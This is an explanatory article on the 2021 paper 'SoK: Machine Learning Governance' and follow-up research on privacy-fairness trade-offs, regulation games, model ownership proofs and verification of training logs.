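# The 2021 paper "SoK: Machine Learning Governance" and the problems it set

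## How the paper defines governance, with its roles, risks and regulation game

Machine learning governance is the set of technical and institutional means that let the parties who own, build, use or regulate a machine learning system hold one another to their obligations. Varun Chandrasekaran, Hengrui Jia, Anvith Thudi, Adelin Travers, Mohammad Yaghini and Nicolas Papernot developed the concept in "SoK: Machine Learning Governance", a preprint of 20 September 2021. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that organizes existing research instead of reporting one new result. Papernot's laboratory, CleverHans, includes the paper in its *Publications* list without naming a conference or journal.

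"SoK: Machine Learning Governance" starts from a conflict of interest. A company that sells predictions gains from accuracy, while the people whose records went into the model carry most of the privacy risk. The paper calls such parties principals. It defines governance as standardising how they deal with each other, from the first data collection to the model's retirement, to balance the benefits of machine learning against its risks.

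The framework in "SoK: Machine Learning Governance" has four parts. Ownership ties data and models to a principal. Accountability depends on ownership and means attributing a failure to someone, either by tracing a known kind of failure or by auditing for unknown ones. Assurance is evidence that a system meets its requirements. Life cycle management covers repair, including the removal of a person's data from a trained model, and retirement. Most of the techniques existed by 2021. The paper's contribution was to arrange them in this framework and to propose treating governance as a game.

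### Roles over a model's life

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a builder picks a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training examples, and lowers that loss by gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. With parameters θ, loss L and step size η, the update is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and repeats the step many times. Each example can therefore leave a trace in the parameters, and these traces cause the privacy problems of trained models.

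Training is one stage in a model's life cycle. It comes after data collection and cleaning, and before testing on unseen data, serving (when people send the model queries), and eventually retirement.

Governance involves six principals. If a hospital commissions a model to flag signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the hospital is the model owner. It sets the task and the requirements, and is accountable for the model in use. A software firm is the model builder, which chooses the architecture and training algorithm and runs the training. The data collector gathers and cleans the scans, and is responsible for whether they represent the patients the model will be used on. Doctors who submit new scans are the end users. The regulator, or trusted arbitrator, sets standards, checks whether the others meet them and imposes penalties. The adversary is anyone who works against the system's purposes,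 such as a competitor who copies the model by querying it or an insurer who wants to find out who was a patient.

One body may hold several of these roles. The hospital is probably its own data collector, and a doctor with a valid login could be the adversary. For simplicity, Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat the body that writes a rule and the body that enforces it as a single regulator. They assume that this regulator is honest, but concede that the assumption may fail where an authoritarian regime uses machine learning.

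### Integrity, privacy and fairness

The paper sorts the risks into three classes. One is integrity, which covers wrong predictions, whether accidental or deliberately caused. A scan from an unfamiliar machine may be unlike anything in the training data, the patient population may change over the years, or a malicious supplier may poison the training set with doctored images. An attacker can also create an adversarial example, an input altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misclassify it.

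The privacy risk is that a model reveals information about its training data. The basic test is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training set. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" when the model's confidence is above some threshold, because confidence tends to be higher on training examples. Membership in a hospital's training set reveals that somebody was a patient there, as Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) point out in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, so the attack can do harm even though the attacker already holds the record. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes membership inference as the simplest meaningful privacy attack, whose success can point to worse problems such as the reconstruction of training data.

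Differential privacy limits this leakage in advance. It is a property of the training procedure, M, and not of any single model. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε, training produces each possible model with nearly the same probability whether or not a given patient's record is included, so the finished model reveals little about that patient. δ is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of records. The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length to limit each record's influence, then adds random noise.

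The scale of ε is easy to misread because ε sits in an exponent. *HIV-PrivFed*, a 2026 paper on models that rank people for HIV testing, gives the upper limit that ε sets on a membership attacker's advantage, where zero means guessing and one means certainty. The limit is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2, 0.96 at ε = 4 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. The formal guarantee therefore excludes almost nothing at ε = 8, but real attacks may fall well short of the limit, so such a model need not leak badly in practice.

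Fairness risks, the third class, stem largely from how people collect and process data. A model that learns from past decisions also learns their biases. There are many measures of fairness, and the paper's example uses demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a certain prediction. If the hospital's model flags 30% of one group and 22% of another, the disparity is 8 percentage points, but this doesn't account for whether the flags are correct. If a disease is more common in one group, flagging both groups at the same rate could mean missed cases, so a regulator might prefer to compare the share of sick patients the model misses in each group. The choice of measure matters because some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

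### Why the risks do not come apart

A regulator might hope to deal with integrity, privacy and fairness in separate rules. The evidence is against it.

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs so that small changes to an input don't change its answer. Song and colleagues attacked models with and without such defences. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, the best membership attack was right 57% of the time against an ordinary model and 76% against an adversarially trained one, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of face images, one defence multiplied the attacker's advantage over guessing by 4.5. The attacker can exploit the fact that the defence works better on training images than on new ones. The defended CIFAR10 model classified 96% of altered training images correctly but only 47% of altered test images.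 The attack figures are worst cases, since the experimenters gave the attacker the best possible threshold.

Protecting privacy can also conflict with robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) examines defences against model inversion, the reconstruction of training examples from a model. For all three general-purpose defences it compares, less leakage went with lower accuracy on adversarial examples.

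Privacy can likewise reduce fairness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500. Without privacy, the network read 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it read 98% of the 2s correctly but only 77% of the 8s. A rare class produces large gradients because the model has not yet learned it, and clipping shrinks large gradients most. The noise then overwhelms the little signal that remains. They found the same pattern in the classification of darker-skinned faces and of tweets in African-American English.

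Newer measurements confirm the effect but suggest it is less consistent. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary networks on six datasets at ε = 5. Privacy significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. It widened the gap in demographic parity on two of the five where that measure applies, including one where the accuracy gap had not grown. Tuning the training settings for private training narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets and removed the effect of privacy on one, although earlier work had suggested that tuning makes the problem disappear. Tuning itself also leaks some information.

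Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a single explanation for both side effects. Their upper bound on a group's test loss includes a privacy term that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its distinguishing features weaken relative to the noise. The network also learns meaningless features from the noise, which makes adversarial examples more damaging. The proof covers small networks and stylised data, but experiments on real data agreed with it.

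Better methods can reduce the conflict. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a lower bound on the clipping threshold, so that training suppresses the gradients of minority groups less. It reports significant accuracy gains for the worst-performing class.

The hospital's loss of accuracy would depend heavily on the type of image. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) lists a study on chest X-rays in which accuracy fell from 99% without differential privacy to about 90% at the strict level of ε = 0.3. In another study, on photographs of skin lesions, it fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3. It is less clear whether the losses fall evenly on patients because, according to the same paper, research in the field has neglected fairness relative to accuracy.

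### Regulation as a game

Reducing one risk may worsen another, and different principals care about different risks, so the outcome depends on who decides what, and in which order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore turned to game theory, specifically Stackelberg games. In these games, a leader commits to a move, anticipating that a follower will observe it and respond in the follower's own interest. Unlike the zero-sum games in some earlier security research, Stackelberg games do not require the players to have exactly opposite interests. For example, a regulator and a hospital may both want an accurate model and disagree only about how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

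"SoK: Machine Learning Governance" illustrates the regulation game with a hypothetical contract to build a model. A regulator moves first and requires a privacy budget ε below 10 and a demographic disparity below 10%. The model owner then sets its own specification and invites two builders to compete for the contract. Each builder looks for the most accurate model within the specification, choosing an architecture, finding data and deciding how to divide the privacy budget across the stages of the work. Neither knows what the other will offer, so this part of the game is simultaneous. After the owner accepts one model, the regulator checks its privacy and fairness and issues fines or rewards, such as a fine proportional to the excess in ε or a tax break for a fairer model. The game then repeats, and the regulator can revise the rules based on the last round.

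The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the choice of limits matters a great deal. An ε just under 10 meets the limit but gives almost no formal guarantee against membership inference. The digit reader that failed on nearly a quarter of the 8s had an ε of 6.23, well within the limit. A disparity rule based on demographic parity might not catch such a failure either. On two of the datasets that Demelius and colleagues used, privacy widened the accuracy gap without significantly widening the parity gap.

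In 2021, "SoK: Machine Learning Governance" presented the game as a diagram, without specifying pay-offs. The paper noted that Nash equilibria, the outcomes from which no player gains by deviating alone, are hard to compute in games of this kind. It suggested correlated equilibria, a broader class in which a shared signal coordinates the players, as a traffic light coordinates drivers.

### SpecGame: putting a price on violations

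Two of the six authors worked the idea out three years later. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define SpecGame, a repeated game between one model builder, a privacy regulator and a fairness regulator. The regulators announce a specification, i.e., a maximum privacy budget ε and a maximum fairness gap γ. The builder releases a model and the regulators measure it, obtaining estimates ε̂ and γ̂. The builder's loss is then

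loss = error + λ_priv · C_priv · max(0, ε̂ − ε) + λ_fair · C_fair · max(0, γ̂ − γ).

If a model meets the specification, the builder's loss is only the model's prediction error. If the model exceeds the limits, the builder also incurs a penalty proportional to the excess. Regulators set the penalty scales, C. The builder's factors, λ, convert penalties into units of error, so they express how much accuracy a penalty is worth to the builder. Regulators cannot observe λ, but they can estimate it by training their own models and measuring how much accuracy improves with a looser privacy budget. For classifying gender in face images, Yaghini and colleagues estimated λ_priv = 0.01 and λ_fair = 0.3.

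In an invented example, the regulator limits the hospital's builder to ε = 3, but the builder uses ε = 5. With λ_priv = 0.01 and a penalty scale C_priv of 1, the excess of 2 adds 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02 to the builder's loss. If the weaker privacy cuts the model's error by 0.03, the builder comes out 0.01 ahead and will violate the limit. The penalty outweighs the gain only when 0.02 × C_priv exceeds 0.03, so C_priv must be above 1.5. The estimate of λ_priv reflects an average error reduction of 0.01 per unit of ε. This builder's error falls by 0.015 per unit, so it can accept a penalty fitted to the average and still come out ahead.

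An algorithm called ParetoPlay simulates the game. It starts with many models trained at different levels of privacy and fairness, and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The players then take turns. On each turn, a player moves one step along the frontier in the direction that lowers its own loss, then trains a new model at that point to correct the estimate of the frontier. The shared frontier acts as the traffic light, and the procedure provably reaches a correlated equilibrium.

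They first ran four games without penalties, three on face images and one on handwritten digits. The builder met the specification at the start but then departed from it to seek higher accuracy, and every game ended in a violation of the privacy or fairness limit.

The order of moves also mattered. When the builder moved first, its models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries (the training method lets a model decline a query when an answer would break the fairness limit). Disparity rose by only 0.02, but the privacy budget ε, which the simulation confined to values between 1 and 10, rose by 4. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should announce their limits before firms build. The comparison comes from a single face dataset, and they warn that recommendations for one task may not apply to another.

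Heavier penalties did not always work better. Penalty scales of 1.5 for privacy and 3 for fairness removed the fairness violations without reducing accuracy, although the model answered fewer queries. Excessive privacy penalties sometimes led to an outcome with a slightly larger privacy budget.

All this depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the builder and the regulators see the same trade-off frontier. According to the paper, they can hold different data as long as the data come from the same underlying population. In one test the regulators used a different face dataset from the builder's, and the game still converged with both limits generally met. But another run, reported in an appendix, failed. The fairness gap on the regulators' data could not grow beyond their limit, so they saw no violation and imposed no penalty, even though the model broke the limit on the builder's own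 data. A health regulator that tests on national records could similarly miss a violation at a hospital that serves an unusual local population.

The other assumption is that regulators can measure privacy. SpecGame treats the audit as a function that returns an estimate of ε, although it acknowledges that estimating the guarantee from a finished model is nearly impossible with a reasonable number of samples. Builders can also miss their own targets. *HIV-PrivFed* set its noise levels to reach an ε between about 1 and 8, but its accounting then gave values between 22.1 and 224.1 for the worst-protected participant.

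Later models of compliance treat detection as a variable. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), on deleting training data, an auditor chooses how intensively to inspect and an operator chooses how thoroughly to comply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler model, in which a firm complies when compliance costs less than ρ(F + L), where F is the fine, L is the damage to the firm's reputation and ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the regulator sanctions it. The authors argue that when statutory fines are large, ρ becomes the limiting factor, and firms will not comply even with a good statute if the regulator lacks resources. SpecGame in effect assumes that the regulator detects every violation. If the hospital's regulator caught a violation only 15% of the time, the penalty scale needed to deter the builder would rise from 1.5 to 10.

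## Proving who owns a model

A regulator can only fine a model's owner if it knows who the owner is, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model's parameters can run it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore treat proof of ownership as a precondition for holding a company responsible for its model's failures. Most of the techniques they survey have the narrower purpose of helping an owner prove that a rival copied its model. An owner who wants to disown a faulty model has no reason to produce the secrets these proofs depend on, so a regulator could probably use these techniques only if it made owners deposit the evidence in advance.

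### Copying a model through its answers

A thief may take the model file itself, for example with an insider's help. Model extraction requires only the access a customer has. The attacker sends the victim's model many unlabelled inputs, records its answers and trains a new model on the pairs. A competitor of the hospital could submit thousands of chest X-rays and use the returned diagnoses as labels instead of paying radiologists to label them. The attacker can also use the copy to look for weaknesses in private.

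Owners can round their model's outputs or add noise to them, but this makes the service worse for honest customers, and attackers can adapt. Extraction queries are also hard to detect because they may look like ordinary ones. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), which Chandrasekaran co-wrote, argues that any reasonably accurate model leaks enough information for extraction. "SoK: Machine Learning Governance" accepts this argument and turns from preventing theft to how an owner can prove that it happened.

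However, extraction may be harder than it looks. According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), published attacks seem powerful mostly because the attackers already have suitable data. One earlier paper reported extracting a text classifier with about 2,000 queries, but researchers in active learning, who try to train models with as few labels as possible, report less impressive results in similar settings. If the 2023 paper is right, a competitor that has its own archive of X-rays is a much greater threat to the hospital than one that doesn't.

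### Watermarks

To watermark a model, the owner trains it partly on a trigger set, a collection of inputs with deliberately wrong labels. The hospital might put a small white square in the corner of some healthy scans and label them "pneumonia". An unrelated model should have no tendency to label them that way. In a dispute, a judge sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts how many of its outputs match the owner's secret labels.

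This works well if the thief copied the file, but ordinary watermarks often don't survive extraction. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) traced this to the network handling the watermark largely with separate neurons, because the watermark has nothing to do with the model's real task. An attacker who queries the model only with ordinary scans never sets off the watermark, so the copy never learns it. In their experiments, extracted copies gave the secret answer only 6 percentage points more often than unmarked models, on average.

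Entangled watermarks make the network use the same neurons for both jobs. On batches that contain triggers, training minimises

loss = L_task − κ · Σ SNNL.

L_task is the usual classification loss, and the sum runs over the network's layers. SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, is high when the network represents the triggers and genuine examples of the target class similarly. Because the formula subtracts it, training pushes the two groups' representations together, and κ sets how strongly. An attacker who copies the model's behaviour on real pneumonia scans then tends to copy the watermark too.

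With entanglement, the average margin over unmarked models rose from 6 to 38 points. The gain varied a lot between datasets, with the margin rising from 0.3 to 66 points on handwritten digits but only from 8 to 19 on CIFAR10. Even with a 19-point margin, an owner could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. The protected models lost 0.81 points of accuracy on average and about 3 at worst.

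No watermark is sure to last long against a determined thief. Jia and colleagues found that substantially weakening their watermark reduced a copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. But in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cite a later survey in which attackers removed watermarks without much loss of accuracy, and they call all such schemes brittle. Asokan reaches a similar conclusion in a May 2025 lecture, *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*.

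### Fingerprints

Chandrasekaran and colleagues called for research into fingerprints, which would identify a model by properties it already has. Fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy, and an owner can fingerprint a model already in use.

One method uses the mistakes that a model shares with its copies. Szyller describes the steps in the conference slides *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*. The owner makes many copies of its own model by extracting it, and trains unrelated models for comparison. It then searches for adversarial examples that fool the copies but not the unrelated models. In a dispute, the judge checks whether these examples also fool the suspect model.

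Training so many models is expensive. Szyller and colleagues add that the developers of some other fingerprints did not test them rigorously against extraction.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data in the suspect model. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned that every stolen copy contains some knowledge from that data, however the thief made it. Training tends to push a model's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another, away from the training examples. The owner's private training examples should therefore lie further from a stolen model's boundaries than new examples do.

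They proved this for a simple linear model. Suppose each input has some informative features and D features of pure noise with variance σ². Training adds each example's noise to the model's weights. On that same example, the noise matches its own contribution to the weights, which raises the example's margin (its distance from the boundary) by Dσ² on average. A new example gets no such increase. For a single example, noise from the rest of a large training set hides the difference, so membership inference does little better than random guessing. Averaging over many examples makes the difference detectable.

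For real networks, the judge measures indirectly, moving an example step by step in a random direction until the suspect model changes its answer, then recording the distance. The judge repeats this 30 times per example, and a small model the owner trained in advance converts the distances into a score. A t-test then compares the scores of private and public examples. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive", so the test cannot show that a model was not stolen.

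On four image datasets, 50 private examples were enough to identify stolen models with more than 99% confidence. Testing 100 examples took fewer than 30,000 queries. The evidence was weaker for some copies made by extraction. With ten examples from CIFAR100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the p-value for these copies was about 0.1, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

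The ownership test in Maini, Yaghini and Papernot's blog post *Is this model mine?* is based on the view that most of a model's value comes from its training data. As "SoK: Machine Learning Governance" acknowledges, the test fails when the data are public, because an innocent builder may have used the same data.

Private data do not fully solve the problem either. Szyller and colleagues split the CIFAR10 training images into two halves and trained a model on each. The test wrongly flagged the second model as stolen from the owner of the first, with a p-value of around 10⁻⁸. Revealing more private examples strengthened the false result. The original experiment did not reveal this error because its independent model was trained on the same public images that the owner used to set up the test.

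They also derived a lower bound on the false positive rate for linear models under certain assumptions about signal and noise. If the owner has m training examples and reveals k of them, the rate exceeds

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For m = 50,000 and D = 10, this gives 49% when the owner reveals ten examples and still 31% when it reveals 10,000. For a hospital, each revealed example is a patient's scan that the suspect may get to see. Two hospitals with similar scanners and patients could also have data similar enough to trigger a false accusation.

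The test can also miss theft. Szyller and colleagues showed that a thief with the owner's entire dataset could train a model that passes as independent. Evading the test lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR10 and 13 on CIFAR100.

Language models need a different test because there is no simple way to step from a passage of text to a decision boundary. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) first examined membership inference, which tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular passage. A leading method had seemed to work on Wikipedia articles, but the articles from the training data were older than the ones they were compared with. When the researchers replaced the training articles with older text that the model had never seen, the method flagged that text just as readily, which showed that it was detecting the text's age.

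Their own test combines 52 membership scores. An author supplies published text that the model may have learned from and comparable unpublished text, such as rejected drafts. The judge uses half of each set to learn which scores are informative for this kind of writing, then runs a t-test on the other half. The researchers tried the test on Pythia, a family of models with known training data. It identified the training text in all 20 collections, using 1,000 passages from each, and raised no false alarms. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. That is a lenient standard for a legal accusation, but many of the values were far smaller.

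The author needs suitable drafts, and the judge needs the model's loss on each passage, which companies may not reveal. Newer methods try to relax these requirements. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the words a model produces. It trains the model further on part of the disputed data and measures how much the model's output changes, since the change is larger for data the model has already seen. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only outputs, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the disputed data. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to remove the need for unpublished text.

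### False claims and timestamps

All of this evidence comes from the accuser, who may be dishonest. Suppose an owner tests a suspect model that sorts images into ten classes. The owner has 50 secret triggers, and an unrelated model matches each secret answer with probability 0.1. Such a model should score about 5. If the matches are independent, the probability of 20 or more is

Σ C(50, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(50−k), for k from 20 to 50,

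or about 2.4 in 100 million. A score of 20 therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of copying.

But this figure assumes that the owner fixed the triggers without knowing how the suspect model would answer. A dishonest accuser could query the suspect model first, pick 50 strange images and record its answers as the "secret" labels. The accuser could then train its own model to give the same answers. The suspect model would match all 50 labels even though it was not copied from the accuser's, so the figure would not be evidence of copying.

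A timestamped commitment prevents this. Before any dispute, the owner computes a short value from its model, triggers and labels, and publishes it on a dated public record. The value does not reveal the triggers, but the owner cannot swap them later without the judge noticing. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the judge check that both models give the secret labels for the triggers, that the revealed triggers match the commitment, and that the accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one. They knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. They also note that a proof-of-learning, or training log, can support a claim only if the two models are identical.

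A timestamp proves when the accuser made the triggers, but not that the accuser made them honestly. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can register adversarial examples as false triggers before the suspect model exists. This works because an adversarial example that fools several models often fools others built for the same task. The table gives their results for an innocent CIFAR10 model with a different architecture and different training images from the accuser's. The threshold is midway between the scores of unrelated models and those of real copies.

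| Evidence | Threshold for "stolen" | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 29% | 94% |
| Entangled watermark | 33% | 69% |
| Fingerprint from adversarial examples | 58% | 94% |
| Dataset inference (normalised effect size) | 81% | 100% |

The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial face analysis service, Rekognition, which matched 68% of the false triggers for an ordinary watermark, above the 42% threshold. Dataset inference could give misleading results even when the accuser was honest. On CIFAR10, an unrelated model could score 90%, higher than the 73% scored by one real copy.

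The attack requires data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private records may be safer. Liu and colleagues considered several defences. A judge could train some unrelated models and reject any triggers that make all of them look stolen, but training them takes a lot of computation. A judge could instead create the triggers itself, but for watermarks it would have to do so for every model that might end up in a dispute. Having the judge create triggers doesn't work for dataset inference, since the accuser can manipulate its training data beforehand.

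Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR10 this reduced the innocent model's score from 94% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% threshold for an ordinary watermark. It also reduced accuracy by 3 points.

Fingerprints are also vulnerable to false ownership claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) attacked three fingerprinting methods and made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies, or closer. It proposes a fingerprint designed to resist such claims.

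### Disputes and the law

In January 2025 OpenAI complained that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had inappropriately copied ChatGPT. Asokan cites the case as an example of model stealing. In principle, an accuser in such a dispute could apply dataset inference to the answers it sent to a suspicious account. But it would also have to show that the rival had not collected the same answers from public websites. Copying may also be permitted, since some companies let customers train models on their outputs. Asokan points to OpenAI's own distillation service and suggests that such copying may become a desirable business.

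Even clear proof of copying may not give the owner a legal remedy. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues explained in 2021, copyright in most jurisdictions does not cover facts. It may cover a collection of facts if the selection or arrangement is original enough, but an alphabetical phone book does not qualify, and a dataset from a routine collection process may not either. Where copyright exists, it restricts copying a substantial part of the collection but not using individual records. Rights over personal data also vary by jurisdiction. Canada leans towards giving people access to their data but not ownership, while some scholars argue that a right of ownership exists in the EU.

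The copyright status of models was no clearer. Because models memorise some of their training data, a court might treat a model as a work derived from that data and protect it only if the builder had added significant original work. The hospital could therefore prove that a competitor had copied its model and still lose a copyright case. However, Maini and colleagues cite legal research suggesting that model stealing could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

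## Using training records to verify training and the deletion of data

Ownership tests look for traces in a finished model. A regulator may also need to know how the model was made: whether the hospital's contractor ran all the training it billed for, which scans it used, and whether a patient's scan is really gone after a deletion request. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that builders should collect evidence for such claims during training, because waiting to inspect the finished model is often too late.

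### Replaying a training run

The survey's main example is proof-of-learning, a log of a training run that a verifier checks by repeating some of its steps. Five of the survey's six authors had helped develop it earlier that year. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an owner could use the log to show that it trained a disputed model, and that a company that distributes training across other people's computers could use it to check that the work was done.

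The builder logs the model's weights every k training steps, a list of the examples in each batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the step size. The builder encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody else can later claim the log as their own.

The verifier first checks the initial weights, which must either look like random draws from the distribution the builder declared or come with their own proof-of-learning. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. On CIFAR10, networks failed the test for randomness after only seven training steps on average.

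Next, the verifier goes through the log one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time and picks the intervals in which the weights moved furthest. For each of these, it loads the weights W_t from the start of the interval, repeats the k steps with the logged batches and settings, and obtains its own weights W′_{t+k}. It accepts the interval if

distance(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ is necessary because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders, so each training step adds a little noise, which accumulates. Jia and colleagues measured this noise as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. On CIFAR10, it was about 0.1% when they repeated single steps. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, it was 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently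 trained model. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 57%, but they did not help with a larger network on CIFAR100 and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to check short intervals, with δ above the noise of an honest replay and well below the distance between independently trained models.

Under the protocol, checking a log should take no more computation, on average, than training the model. Forging a log should take at least as much computation as training, so that a thief who has to forge one gains little from stealing the model.

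The first requirement is easy to meet. The CIFAR10 run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. If the builder saves the weights every 12 steps and the verifier repeats one interval per epoch, the verifier repeats 2,400 steps, about 3% of the run. But each epoch shuffles the examples again, so the probability that a given example appears in at least one repeated interval is 1 − (1 − 12/390)^200, or 99.8%. A verifier that checked the hospital's model this way would see nearly every patient's scan.

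### Three assumptions without proofs

Jia and colleagues showed in experiments that several forging strategies failed, but they had no general proof that their method met the second requirement. In August 2021, a month before the survey appeared, Zhang and colleagues reported the first of several forgeries that took less computation than training.

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped analyze what had gone wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the protocol's security depends on three assumptions, each of which leads to an open question about how neural networks learn.

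One assumption is that an honest step can always be reproduced to within a known bound. The original protocol used the same δ throughout, but the noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training. A δ wide enough for the noisiest step leaves a forger room at all the others. Fang and colleagues proved that for each step there is a smallest threshold that still accepts a required share of honest replays, but nobody knows how to calculate it. As a partial remedy, they compare the logged update g with the replayed update g′ and require

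‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

With α = 1, the difference between the two updates is shorter than either update, so the angle between them is at most 60 degrees. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers could not show that it would stop future ones.

The protocol also assumes that the intervals the verifier checks represent the whole run. That would be true if any invalid step elsewhere made at least one of the checked steps invalid too. To choose intervals with this property, the verifier would need to know which updates the final model depends on, and researchers who study training algorithms have not settled this. A verifier who follows the rule of checking the largest updates judges each update in isolation, and a forger who knows the rule can influence which intervals the verifier picks.

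Choosing intervals at random removes that influence but leaves the result to chance. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 logged intervals are invalid and the verifier checks 50. The probability of finding at least one is

1 − C(980, 50) / C(1000, 50) ≈ 64.5%.

Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take nearly 140 checks. If only one interval is invalid, 50 checks find it 5% of the time. Random checks therefore work much better against a builder who skipped a large part of the training than against one who changed a single step.

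The third assumption is that knowing the final weights doesn't make it easier to produce a valid log. A deep network's loss has many local minima, and many training paths may lead to each of them. It is an open problem in learning theory whether knowing one minimum reduces the computation needed to find a path to it. Fang and colleagues had neither a practical attack on this assumption nor a proof of it.

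### Newer training checks

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder task: the verifier should learn which data produced a model, even if the builder is willing to spend more on deception than on training. They use the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d.

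This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. The verifier can test a small sample from every interval this way without repeating any training, then replay only the intervals that look suspicious.

The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much data a builder skipped. By definition, 10% of unseen examples fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for unseen data. If only 3% of the examples the builder claims to have used fall in that range, the builder skipped at most about 30% (3/10) of the claimed examples.

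Choi and colleagues also derive the random seed from the dataset itself. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the builder cannot choose either to help a forgery. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training and, in experiments on two language models, countered all the attacks published by then. They are not provably robust, and Choi and colleagues concede that a verifier will almost certainly miss a change to only a few examples. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights.

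Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that earlier schemes repeatedly failed because their acceptance rules were based on intuition. They modelled a wide range of attacks mathematically, then derived a rule that separates honest logs from forged ones. Their scheme borrows trajectory matching, a technique for making small synthetic datasets that steer training along the same path as the original data. It resisted the attacks that had broken earlier schemes, but the theoretical argument covers only attacks that fit their mathematical model of attacks.

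*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids replaying training. It splits training into segments and embeds a watermark in each, computed from the weights at the end of the previous segment. The verifier reads the chain of watermarks without needing the training data, using 1.5% to 10% of the resources that older checks require. Forging a chain took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one, so at the low end a forger needs only 10% more. The security argument also assumes that attackers want to sell the model on a marketplace that requires a valid watermark.

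The most thorough replay scheme so far is *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), designed for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights, because operations such as clipping can shrink the effect of tampering on the weights. It also compares the whole spread of differences, since a single distance can miss a large change to a few parameters. Su, Yao and colleagues ran the same training on several kinds of graphics processor to measure how much gradients from honest training differ. The provider commits to its log before a random draw decides which intervals a committee will replay, and it loses a deposit if it fails the check.

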